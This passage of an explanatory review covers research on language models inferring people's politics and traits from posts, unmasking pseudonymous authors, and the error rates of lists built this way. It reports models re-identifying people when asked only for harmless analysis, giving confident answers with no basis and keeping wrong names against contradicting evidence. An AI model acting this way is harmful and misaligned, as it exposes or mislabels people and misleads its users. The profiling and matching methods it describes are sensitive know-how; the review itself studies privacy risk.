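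The general discussion may also have included political posts. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums into categories from their short descriptions, and it put MarchAgainstNazis under society, climateskeptics under science and AskLibertarians under philosophy. Posts in such forums can state a political position outright. To address this, Lee and colleagues trained another program to recognise political text and removed whatever it flagged from the general discussion of half the users. GPT-4o then scored 0.72 for whole users on Reddit by the maximum-confidence method, and 0.67 on Debate.org, so its success did not depend on the texts that the filter caught. But the filter scored only 0.67 on Reddit at telling political texts from others, so it probably missed a fair amount of political text.

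The study also used human readers to check that people whose comments do well in a partisan forum really support that party. Five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan forums, each with the title of the post it replied to, and guessed the writer's party. They were right 85 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92 per cent of the time. The comments were openly political, so these figures do not show how well a person would do with harbour_wren's posts. The Reddit labels also contain some error, since the majority vote contradicted them in four of the 50 cases.

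### Topics and words

Among the 22 general categories on Debate.org, GPT-4o inferred affiliation better in those closer to politics. Lee and colleagues measured closeness by turning texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the averages. The correlation between closeness and score was 0.57 for debates and 0.62 for their titles, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

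Shared users are another possible explanation, because the categories closer in meaning to politics also tended to share more users with it. GPT-4o did better in categories whose users overlapped more with those of the politics category, with a correlation of 0.63. People who argue about politics may use the same vocabulary and habits of argument when they discuss health or films. The two explanations are hard to separate, since politically active users also make a category's conversation more political. If the people matter as much as the subject, a political enthusiast's remarks about cars will reveal more than harbour_wren's, and the scores overstate how well a model can infer her affiliation.

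To see which words went with confident guesses, Lee and colleagues averaged the confidence GPT-4o reported across all texts containing a given word. Words such as "penny", "foods", "space" and "car" had low averages. "Tax", "abortion" and "climate" had high averages, as one would expect, but so did "Tesla" in discussions of cars, "boomer" in entertainment and "Taylor Swift" in music. GPT-4o was also more accurate on texts with high-confidence words, so its confidence ratings were informative.

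The model must have picked up how people used words, not just how often each party used them, because "abortion" and "minimum wage" were among the most informative words even though both parties used them about equally. The model also needs context to interpret "Tesla", since both owners and detractors use the word. Among car forums, the study's users were most active in CyberStuck, whose members make fun of Tesla's Cybertruck.

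These averages do not prove that any one word changed the model's answer. A text that mentions Tesla may contain other clues, and isolating the word's effect would require deleting it and running the model again. The associations will also go out of date, because the link between owning a Tesla and a person's politics depends on what the company's chief executive has done lately, and a model's training text stops at a fixed date.

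Researchers have found similar unevenness for traits other than party. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, tested whether a language model's numerical representations of Reddit comments contain information about the writer's gender, age group, country and personality type. They trained simple classifiers on the representations of more than a million comments, rather than asking the model to guess. A forum's subject was a poor guide to what its members revealed. A forum for people with one personality type was among the weaker ones for predicting personality and other traits, while forums about money did well because people there describe their jobs, plans and households.

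Agarwalla and Sayer report macro F1 gains of 0.25 for gender and 0.20 to 0.23 for the personality traits over a program that always guesses the most common answer. These gains are smaller than they sound. When two classes are equally common, always giving the same answer scores only 0.33, so a gain of 0.25 brings the score to about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

### People who never declared a side

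Lee and colleagues studied only people who had publicly taken a side, either on a profile or by winning approval in a partisan forum. Fewer than one in ten Debate.org users had named one of the two parties. The researchers acknowledge that people who disclose or signal their politics may differ from those who don't.

Cohen and Ruths measured how large such a difference can be. They collected the latest 1,000 tweets of each person in three samples of American Twitter users. The first sample consisted of 397 governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives, and the second of 1,837 people whose profiles declared an allegiance. The third was meant to represent ordinary users. It consisted of people who did not declare a side but mentioned politics often enough for a human reader to work out which side they were on. Only 262 of 10,000 random users fit that description.

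Cohen and Ruths trained and tested a standard classifier on politicians, and it was right 91 per cent of the time. When trained and tested on ordinary users, it barely reached 65 per cent. Labelling every one of those users a Democrat would have been right 60 per cent of the time, because 157 of the 262 were Democrats. When the classifier trained on politicians was applied to ordinary users, it was right 11 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The words that distinguish a Republican senator from a Democratic one evidently mislead the classifier when ordinary people use them.

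A language model may not fail in quite that way, because it is trained on text from all sorts of people rather than trained on one narrow sample and then applied to another. But its accuracy should still fall as people say less about politics, and Lee and colleagues' scores are likewise lower for general discussion than for political discussion.

Even the ordinary users in Cohen and Ruths's study were unusually political, because the researchers could label only people who had said something about politics. They thought that many Twitter users, perhaps most, never express a political view, and that reliably labelling those people was virtually impossible with their methods. harbour_wren is one of those people, so a test that relies on public political statements for its labels cannot include her, however good the model is.

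The tests also don't allow "neither" as an answer. Lee and colleagues' prompt accepted only the two parties, and their samples contained nobody who belonged to neither. In an American forum of 300 Democrats, 300 Republicans and 400 people who support no party, a model that is right about 69 per cent of the partisans would label 414 of them correctly and 186 wrongly. It would also assign a party to the other 400 people, so only 41 per cent of its labels would be correct. Discarding low-confidence guesses could reduce the damage, but only if the model is less confident about people with no party, which cannot be tested on a sample made up entirely of partisans.

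The omission is older than language models. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017) that automatic methods had succeeded only at telling declared liberals from declared conservatives in the United States. They replaced the two labels with a seven-point scale that included moderates. Nearly a decade later, the two-way choice is still common because it is easy to score.

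Tests with equal numbers on each side are also easier than most real uses. A random guess between two equally large parties is right half the time, but when someone is searching for members of a small group, most random guesses are wrong.

Lee and colleagues' data are all in English and concern American parties, which makes the task unusually well suited to a language model. The United States has two dominant parties whose supporters differ in where they live and what they buy, and much English text discusses those differences. A model may have much less evidence to work with in a country with eight parties, or in one where people rarely argue online about which singer belongs to which side. Lee and colleagues call for tests in other languages and political systems.

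They also warn that nobody outside the companies knows what text the models were trained on. Debate.org profiles that stated a party were public for years, so GPT-4o could have been trained on some of them and might have recalled a person's party instead of inferring it. Staab and colleagues searched for memorised text in their own data and found only a few common web links and quotations, but they used a different dataset.

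Finally, both models that Lee and colleagues used are old. Their version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced it. Newer models would probably score higher on the same texts, but it is hard to say how much higher, because some people's posts may contain no trace of their politics for any model to detect.

### Starting from a username

In all the tests described so far, researchers collected the posts and gave them to the model. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, had the models collect the posts themselves. They gave only a username on X (formerly Twitter) to models that can browse the web, and asked for the owner's age, gender, social class and political orientation. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and a browsing version of Llama-3-8B all looked up the accounts and never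 refused.

For one experiment, the researchers created 48 fictitious people, one for every combination of four age groups, two genders, two political orientations and three social classes. GPT-4o wrote 30 posts for each, and research assistants published them over 15 days. X suspended 21 of the accounts, which left 27. The design is partly circular, because GPT-4o wrote the posts to express a political orientation, and other models, or the same one, then inferred that orientation from the posts. The conservative characters go to church, bake and listen to country music, and the liberal ones drink matcha and attend protests, which are clearer signals than real people usually give.

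With 27 accounts, none of the differences between models is reliable. Llama did comparatively well on political orientation overall, but it got every conservative account wrong, so its whole score came from the liberals. The models also produced answers for the suspended accounts, where only a name and a profile picture remained visible, and their accuracy on politics was about the same there. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the models relied on names and pictures throughout. Mistral, another browsing model, also produced answers, but when the researchers asked it to explain one, its reply was that it could not look at individual Twitter accounts at all. Someone who saw only its answers could not have known that they had no basis.

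The other experiment avoids several weaknesses of the samples described above. In 2018 an earlier research team had surveyed people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, who gave their Twitter usernames and answered questions about themselves, including their politics. Of those accounts, 1,384 were still active under the same name. Only 18 per cent of the original participants lived in the United States, and 43 per cent lived in Britain. Participants reported their politics in the survey, whether or not they had ever mentioned them on Twitter, so the sample could include people like harbour_wren, as well as moderates.

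Political orientation was the hardest of the four traits to infer on this sample, and gender the easiest. GPT-4o inferred political orientation correctly more than half the time, and o3 less than half the time. GPT-4o was significantly worse at recognising conservatives than liberals or moderates.

Alizadeh and colleagues describe results above 50 per cent as well above chance, since there were three possible answers. Chance is a low standard here because the researchers had merged the middle three of the survey's five answers, which ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, into one moderate group. That group probably contained most of the participants, so a program that called everyone moderate might have matched or beaten GPT-4o. Without knowing the group's size, we cannot tell whether the models learned anything about these people's politics from their accounts. This test comes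 closest to ordinary users, and its results are the least encouraging for anyone hoping to label them.

Language models may be able to profile even people who post nothing. UNSW Media's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026) describes a study in which models inferred traits including political preference from the 435,000 Facebook advertisements shown to 891 Australians.

### Newer models that investigate

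Reading one text at a time would probably miss hill_repeats's religion, because the only clue is spread over years of running logs. *What Your Posts Reveal* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such clues and a program, Argus, to find them. Argus runs on much newer models than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

The test consists of 50 invented users, each with ten posts, and 1,569 images in all. To make the posts realistic, the researchers first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and on Rednote, a Chinese platform for sharing everyday life. They noted how people reveal personal information, for example through a badge on a desk or a station that appears in several photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro then created the users and their posts based on these patterns. Each user has up to 28 hidden attributes, including religious belief,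 political tendency, hobbies, income and home address. The posts reveal about 16 attributes per user. In 63 per cent of cases, a reader has to combine several posts to find the attribute.

Argus works somewhat like a detective with a notebook:

1. It skims every post and image and records what it sees, such as a shop sign or a uniform.
2. It proposes guesses about the person that would explain several of these observations.
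3. For each guess, it chooses a way to check, such as reading small print in an image, searching the web or consulting a map.
4. It keeps a guess if the evidence supports it, drops it if the evidence contradicts it, and otherwise leaves it open in case a later clue settles the matter.
5. When it runs out of useful checks or reaches its budget, it writes a profile from the guesses that it has kept.

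Peng and colleagues score a profile by how specific and how sensitive its correct guesses are. Each attribute has a sensitivity from 1 to 5, and political tendency is one of their examples of the highest level. Each guess earns a mark between 0 and 1 for how precisely it matches the truth. The privacy exposure score is the average of these marks, weighted by sensitivity:

exposure = sum of (mark × sensitivity) / sum of sensitivities

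Suppose a user's posts reveal three attributes: religion (sensitivity 5), home address (4) and favourite food (1). A program identifies the family of religions but not the religion itself, which scores 0.5. It misses the address and gets the food exactly right. It has found something about two of the three attributes, or 67 per cent, and its exposure score is (0.5 × 5 + 0 × 4 + 1 × 1) / 10, or 0.35.

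Argus scored 0.55 and found some information on 71 per cent of the attributes. The best competing method, a single agent with the same tools but without the notebook of open guesses, scored 0.44 and found some information on 63 per cent. A language model that saw only the text scored 0.22. Argus's advantage was greatest where the clues lay in different posts (0.56 against 0.39), and it vanished when the researchers removed the record that links observations across posts. A program like Argus could plausibly detect that hill_repeats's night runs follow the lunar calendar.

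More surprisingly, when the checks were removed, Argus found something about more of the attributes (74 per cent), but its exposure score fell to 0.50. Without having to verify its guesses, it made more of them, and they were vaguer. Someone who compiles labels and counts only how many match would therefore be tempted to leave the checks out.

These results are weaker evidence about affiliation than the list of attributes suggests. The overall scores combine religion and politics with food preferences and pets, so a program could score well while being poor at inferring both religion and politics. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented the posts and is also one of the models that Argus uses to investigate them. The 104 volunteers who rated the accounts gave them between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 5 on different aspects of authenticity, which suggests that the posts look natural but does not establish that real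 people reveal as much. Each clue was planted deliberately, and another language model judged whether each guess matched the truth.

The scoring also does not penalize guesses about attributes that the posts don't reveal, though these errors matter a great deal to the person labelled. It measures recall, the share of attributes revealed by the invented users' posts (about 780 of the 1,393 in the test) that the program recovers. If a runner kept odd hours for a month to accompany a fasting friend, the program could label the runner Muslim without lowering its score.

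## From a guess to a list of named people: identification and error

When a program guesses that harbour_wren votes Democratic, it labels a username. To list the Democrats in her town, someone would also need her real name, unless she posts under it, and would have to run the program on the other residents' accounts. Linking accounts to names and classifying a whole population both produce errors that the tests of party inference did not measure.

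### Finding the person behind an account

Deanonymisation used to take an expert, structured data and a lot of time. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched film ratings that Netflix had released without names to public profiles on the film site IMDb. They looked for records with films in common and treated a shared film as stronger evidence if few people had rated it.

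Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave a similar task to agents, which are language models that can run code or search the web by themselves. Each agent received two slightly altered ratings from one person and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 56.0 to 60.2 per cent for the older method. In another experiment, Claude 4.5 linked anonymous records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the researchers had asked only for a harmless analysis of the data.

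Ordinary posts are harder to match than ratings because they don't come in a table. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers already knew who these users were because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and personal web addresses from the summary. An agent then searched the web for the person described. It identified 226 of the 338 users correctly, named the wrong person 25 times and almost always gave no name for the rest. Its recall was 67 per cent at 90 per cent precision, at a cost of between one and four dollars per person.

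The agent did worse on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and named the wrong person for five others. Among 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, it identified nine and misidentified one. Much of their writing was generic advice about software and mentioned no employer or project that could identify them.

All these people had revealed who they were somewhere. To test people who expected anonymity, Lermen and colleagues used interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with identifying details redacted. They chose 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers, checking by hand, judged nine to be right. The other two interviews contradicted the named person's academic profile. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully verify these figures. *LLM Anonymization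 Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) has the same limitation, because it also relied on manual comparison and no participant confirmed an identification.

Repeating a search is an easy but partial check on the name it returns. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, including those with people outside science. The agent pointed to a particular person in 72 of them. Wen and Li then repeated each search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up at least three times, which left 42. A name that keeps coming up may still be wrong, because the same misleading clue can lead every search to the same person.

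### Matching two databases

An agent on the open web handles one person at a time, and it is hard to tell how much of its success is due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a method that matches people in one database to accounts in another, in four stages they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extraction stage, a language model condenses everything a person has written into a short profile of their work, home, interests and other details. In the search stage, the program turns the profiles into numbers, as Lee and colleagues did with debates, and shortlists the accounts closest in meaning. In the reasoning stage, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely match, or none. In the calibration stage, the researchers score how plausible each match is and discard those below a threshold. They can set the threshold so that, for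 example, 99 in 100 of the remaining matches are right, and measure how many people the method still finds.

They tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The older method in the table is Narayanan and Shmatikov's, adapted to compare attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages.

| | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
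| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Most of the gain at high precision came from having a model read the shortlist. But the older method was at a disadvantage because it was designed for film ratings. A fairer comparison used 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films both in the largest film forum and in smaller ones. Both methods received the same list of films, estimated ratings and dates for each user, and had to match each user's activity in the large forum to their activity in the smaller ones. The language models found only 8.5 per cent of users at 90 per cent precision and 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent precision, where the older method found none.

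People who had posted more were much easier to identify. At 90 per cent precision, the method found 3.1 per cent of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Larger databases make matching harder, but not by much. When the researchers increased the Hacker News pool from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell from 68.3 to 55.2 per cent. They estimate, by extending the trend, that recall would be about 45 per cent for a million accounts, more than ten times the largest pool they tested. These experiments used models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have since surpassed them.

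### People who are not in the database

In the experiments above, every person had a matching account to find. Someone searching for a real person's secret account doesn't know whether it exists, and each person without one is another chance to accuse a stranger. Lermen and colleagues studied this with Reddit users whose histories they had split into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart. For about 5,000 users, the later part was in the database, and for another 5,000 it was missing. Precision then depends on four quantities:

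precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match in the database. Of those people, the method matches a share T to the correct account and a share M to the wrong one. It also wrongly matches a share F of the people who have no match.

Lermen and colleagues report that their method still finds at least 9 per cent of matchable people at 90 per cent precision when only one person in 10,000 has a match. This result is very uncertain. With π at 0.0001 and T at 0.09, precision can reach 90 per cent only if F is below about one in a million. A single false match among 5,000 people would make F one in 5,000 and reduce precision to about 4 per cent. The result therefore depends on a threshold at which none of the 5,000 happened to produce a false match, and 5,000 people are far too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

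False matches are much more common at looser thresholds. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether an AI company could recognise customers who had switched to an anonymising service by comparing their new conversations with their old ones. They set a threshold that let the method match 10 per cent of strangers to a known customer. At that threshold, it recognised at least one conversation from 50 to 75 per cent of the customers in a set of about 30 programmers, but from at most about 10 per cent in a larger, more varied set. If 100 customers like those in the larger set and 1,000 strangers used the service, the company would correctly recognise at most about ten customers and mistake about 100 strangers for customers.

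Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests probably overstate how many careful users the method would find, because people who link their accounts publicly may not care about anonymity. They also suspect that the models' training text included Hacker News and Reddit, although memory alone would not explain why extra reasoning improved the results. They argue that the rate of wrong matches should also apply to ordinary users, because a well-calibrated method should not guess wrongly more often about them.

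Wen and Li's results cast doubt on that argument. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the right name for each. Among the names the models gave with high confidence, 90 per cent were right for professors but only 48 per cent for actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's post, field and publications together point to one person, while an actor shares film credits with a large cast. Precision measured on programmers with LinkedIn profiles may therefore overstate precision for actors, and nobody knows what it would be for harbour_wren's neighbours.

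### Recognising an author from the writing itself

A person's writing style can also reveal who they are. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, looked for reviews by the same author among 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They started from one review and shortlisted the 2,000 most similar. They divided these at random into groups of ten, and a language model picked the two in each group that most resembled the first review. The chosen reviews went into new groups, and the process repeated until no more than 20 were left. They ran this tournament five times and ranked the reviews by total points, with later rounds counting for more.

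Only the reviewers could tell whether the results were right, so nine volunteers tried the method on 25 reviews they had written. At least one of the top five results was by the same person in seven cases (28 per cent), and at least one of the top 20 was in eleven (44 per cent). Random picks would have succeeded 0.03 and 0.13 per cent of the time. Someone who treated all 20 texts on a typical shortlist as the reviewer's work would still be wrong about nearly all of them. The method worked better on posts by 1,500 bloggers, where the top five included another post by the same author 74 per cent of the time.

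Even a correct result only links one anonymous text to another, and someone still has to connect them to a name. The newest models can sometimes name the author directly. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a single text and no web access, correctly named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 conference reviews that had never been public. It also gave the right username for 69 per cent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Results vary widely between models. *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol named 22.3 per cent of the reviewers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 5.4 per cent.

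Conference reviewers publish papers under their own names, and Iyyer finds that accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training text. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages, but could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names. If harbour_wren has written only under that username, a model may recognise her style but give only the username, not her name. A single post might be enough to identify her by name if she also writes a signed column for the county newspaper.

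### Classifying a million accounts

Suppose that a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, each with a different owner, and that 1 per cent of the owners belong to some group. Someone with access to all the accounts (platforms can restrict this access) runs a classifier on them. It has 80 per cent recall, so it finds 8,000 of the 10,000 members. These rates are made up for illustration. The accuracy of the resulting list depends mostly on the false-positive rate, because the classifier could wrongly flag any of the 990,000 non-members.

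| | False-positive rate 20% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Members labelled | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Non-members labelled | 198,000 | 9,900 |
| Total labelled | 206,000 | 17,900 |
| Precision | about 4% | about 45% |

When a group is small, a classifier that is right about 99 per cent of non-members can still produce a list on which most people do not belong to the group. If half the owners were members, even the worse classifier would correctly label 400,000 people as members and wrongly label 100,000, a precision of 80 per cent. A good score in a test with equal numbers of members and non-members is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can accurately identify members of a small group.

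To reach 90 per cent precision in the example without losing recall, the classifier could wrongly label only about 890 of the 990,000 non-members, or fewer than one in 1,100. Nobody could confirm such a low rate without testing the classifier on many thousands of people known to be outside the group. Lee and colleagues' tests of party inference included only supporters of the two parties, so they don't measure how often a model wrongly labels people who support neither. On general Reddit talk, GPT-4o assigned about three in ten of those users to the wrong party, so the 20 per cent error rate assumed in the example is not especially pessimistic for a model of that age.

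Adding names makes the list less accurate. If 90 per cent of the links from accounts to names are right, and linking errors are independent of labelling errors, then 7,200 of the 8,000 accounts that really belong to members get the right name. The better classifier produces 17,900 labels, so about 40 per cent of the names on its list are correct. Of the other 10,700 entries, 9,900 come from accounts whose owners were never members. In the remaining 800, the classifier was right about the account, but the label went to someone else, who may never have used the platform and cannot explain posts they did not write.

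Linking and labelling errors are unlikely to be independent. About 45 per cent of the names would be correct if every wrong link fell on an account the classifier had already mislabelled, and about 35 per cent if every wrong link fell on a real member. People who write a lot about themselves are probably easier both to name and to classify, which would raise the share of correct names. But members who have reason to fear the label may disguise themselves more carefully, so that more of the wrong links fall on them. Wen and Li's figures for professors and actors also suggest that the share of correct names would vary a lot across the list.

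### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Whoever draws up the list can require more confidence before labelling anyone. In the example, suppose that a stricter threshold halves recall to 40 per cent and cuts the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent. The classifier now labels 4,000 members and 990 non-members, which raises precision to about 80 per cent. There are 8,910 fewer non-members on the list, but it misses 6,000 of the 10,000 members instead of 2,000.

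Whether missing some members is a problem depends on the purpose. A campaign that wants to send leaflets to likely supporters can tolerate missing some. A security service that fears overlooking one dangerous person has a reason to lower the threshold and accept many more false labels. Members who don't want to be found are better off with a high threshold.

The recall lost by raising precision varies between tasks. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, going from 90 to 99 per cent precision reduced recall by about a sixth on Hacker News and by two thirds among the film fans. A list of a group's members made with a strict threshold consists mainly of the people who have revealed most in their posts.

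Most of these thresholds use a model's own confidence rating, which was also informative in Lee and colleagues' Reddit tests. In Wen and Li's experiment, the six strongest models with web search got 18 to 45 per cent of all their names right, but 89 to 97 per cent of those they rated "high" or "very high" in confidence. Keeping only these names also discarded some correct ones, and the number varied by model.

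A threshold that works for one model can fail for another. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a name "very high", it was right 97 per cent of the time, but only 44 per cent of its "high" names were correct. About 99 per cent of DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" names were correct when it could search the web, and about 55 per cent when it could not. The ratings alone don't show this, so whoever sets the threshold has to test the model on people whose identity or affiliation they already know, and who resemble the people on the list.

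### Why a good explanation proves little

Agents usually give reasons with their answers, and the reasons can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Suppose an agent identifies a woman as harbour_wren because she lives near the right library branch, drives an electric car and likes Taylor Swift. All of this may be true, but if 10,000 adults live near the branch, 5 per cent of them drive electric cars and a fifth of those like the singer, then 100 people fit the description. On these invented figures, the woman has a 1 per cent chance of being harbour_wren. A reader can check every fact in the explanation without noticing the other 99 people, because they aren't mentioned in it.

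Lermen and colleagues give a simplified, invented example of how their method compares film fans. Two people praise the same actor, the same rooftop fight and its neon lighting, and the model matches them with 0.94 confidence because three such details are "unlikely to co-occur by chance". But all three details come from one scene, and anyone who enjoyed the fight might mention them together, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

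Models can also keep an answer despite evidence against it. Wen and Li replaced identifying details in some interviews with plausible false ones. Several models noticed the resulting contradictions, attributed them to transcript errors and kept the name they had already chosen. When the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model did not choose them, it gave a specific wrong name 81.6 per cent of the time, rather than a vague description. An explanation for a wrong name would look much like an explanation for a right one. Testing whether explanations help to distinguish right names from wrong ones would require comparing the explanations given for each.

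### Totals and individuals

The classifier that labels 198,000 people wrongly could still be useful to a researcher who only wants to know how large the group is. If the researcher knows the error rates, simple algebra removes their effect:

share of members = (share labelled − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, the classifier labels 20.6 per cent of accounts as group members, so the estimated share of members is (0.206 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 1 per cent, which matches the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

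The correction is unreliable when the group is small. If the true false-positive rate were 19.5 per cent and the researcher assumed 20, the estimate would be about 0.18 per cent, less than a fifth of the true figure. Comparing towns can be safer. If the error rates are the same in two towns, the town with more members will also have more labelled accounts, although the gap between the towns will look smaller than it is. If the classifier makes more false positives in one town, perhaps because people there write differently, the comparison can rank the towns in the wrong order.

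A researcher who publishes only the total names nobody, and people who were labelled wrongly need never find out. A list of names can't be corrected the way a total can. Even if its owner knew the exact error rates, they could work out only that about 8,000 of the 206,000 people on it are members, not which ones.

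## Studies with users and tests of protection

The surest way to avoid being listed as a supposed member of a group is not to post clues to membership. Lermen and colleagues advise people with pseudonymous accounts to ask themselves whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. Many people apparently cannot answer that question, so the advice does not help them.

### Whether people foresee what a post reveals

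Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, surveyed 240 American adults recruited through Prolific. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each participant read four short comments from a set of 32 that a language model had written for privacy research. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation or relationship status. Participants, who did not know that there was only one, rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight on a five-point scale. The researchers then revealed the trait, asked participants how much this concerned them, and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it.

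On average, participants recognised the exposed trait 48 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 40 per cent, because two of the five answers counted as recognising it. Participants did best with location (67 per cent) and worst with occupation (21 per cent, well below chance). Eight per cent recognised the trait in all four comments, and 14 per cent in none. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

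This measure favours suspicious participants, since someone who thinks every trait is exposed never misses one. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated a score that gives half its weight to recognising the exposed trait and half to ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58, only slightly better than the 0.50 they would have scored by rating every trait "very unlikely", or every trait "very likely", without reading the comments. Random answers have a lower expected score, 0.40, because the neutral middle answer always counts as wrong.

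About 28 per cent of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they were shown, and 44 per cent were at least slightly concerned about all of them. These figures are a poor guide to how hill_repeats would feel, because participants had not written the comments, the question was about typing them into a chatbot, and neither politics nor religion was among the traits.

Even when participants knew which trait to hide, only 27.6 per cent of their rewrites stopped a model from inferring it. ChatGPT, with the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with half the comments. The researchers also tested Rescriber, a tool that looks for personal details and either replaces them with placeholders or makes them more general. Placeholders succeeded in 24 per cent of comments and generalisation in 12 per cent, counting only the 78 per cent of comments in which Rescriber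 found anything to change. Over all the comments, the rates would be about 19 and 9 per cent. Rescriber is designed to catch explicit details, and most of these clues were implicit.

One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to a famous palace but kept the monarch and the halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented this inference by calling the palace a local ghost story spot and changing the monarch to a man. Another participant tried to hide that a commenter drove a taxi by changing "driving them around" to "gave them rides", but the new wording still hinted at the job.

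Rewording of this kind was the most common strategy and the least successful. It appeared in about 60 per cent of the 124 rewrites the researchers examined, and worked in 37 per cent of those cases. Deleting the clue worked 63 per cent of the time, and replacing it with something more general worked 67 per cent. The researchers chose the 124 to include similar numbers of successes and failures where they could, so these rates are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often people succeed.

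### How people react to a profile of themselves

*The Neighborhood* (Yu, Símon and Wilson, 2026) describes a simulated social network that shows people what a model infers from their own behaviour. Participants thought they were testing a new platform. They created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following, while a language model played all the other users. Afterwards, the researchers explained that GPT-4o could profile them from this activity and offered each a report. Of 270 recruits, 44 declined, eight had technical problems and 218 received a report.

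The researchers compared the reports with the details that Prolific held about the participants. GPT-4o had correctly inferred gender for 78 per cent of them and age group, out of five, for 43 per cent. In Yu and colleagues' own earlier test with Reddit posts, the figures were 76 and 41 per cent. They describe the increase of two percentage points as a marked improvement and suggest that it came from including likes and follows. Participants who did more on the site rated their reports as more accurate, but the correlation was only 0.09. Some participants had stated their region on their profiles, so the model did not always have to infer it.

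Participants called correct guesses surprising and impressive, and some were "freaked out". Minutes after the demonstration, 56.7 per cent said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online, but the researchers did not check whether anyone later behaved differently. Some of any change might consist of people saying less about harmless things, the start of a chilling effect.

People may be less alarmed by inferences from a service they chose to use. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied private chat histories, not public posts. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users uploaded their conversations to a program that listed what a model could infer from them. Each participant rated about twelve inferences, half of which they picked themselves and half of which the program judged most sensitive, for a total of 215 ratings.

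Most participants were more curious than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. Told that she might be socially isolated, one woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She did not dispute it, but she had not expected that anyone could infer it from her chats. hill_repeats would probably be just as surprised by what people can infer from his start times.

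Participants were uncomfortable far more often with inferences they rated inaccurate (22 of 34) than with those they rated accurate (15 of 166). In one case, a participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the program treated details from it as facts about the participant. One accurate but unwelcome inference was about legal records that touched on gender identity, which the participant called "a little bit of a violation" given the political climate.

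Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, as Nissenbaum's theory would predict. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company itself, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. One participant reasoned that by using ChatGPT they had accepted its side of the bargain. hill_repeats has made no bargain with a stranger who profiles his running logs, so these ratings may overstate how acceptable he would find such a profile. The eighteen participants were also willing to upload their chat histories, so they are unlikely to be typical.

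### Rewriting a post before publishing it

If people are bad at spotting and removing clues, a language model could do it for them. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, developed a method called adversarial anonymisation, which uses a model's ability to guess traits as a way of finding what to remove:

1. One model, the adversary, reads the text and tries to infer the traits that the author wants to hide, giving its reasons.
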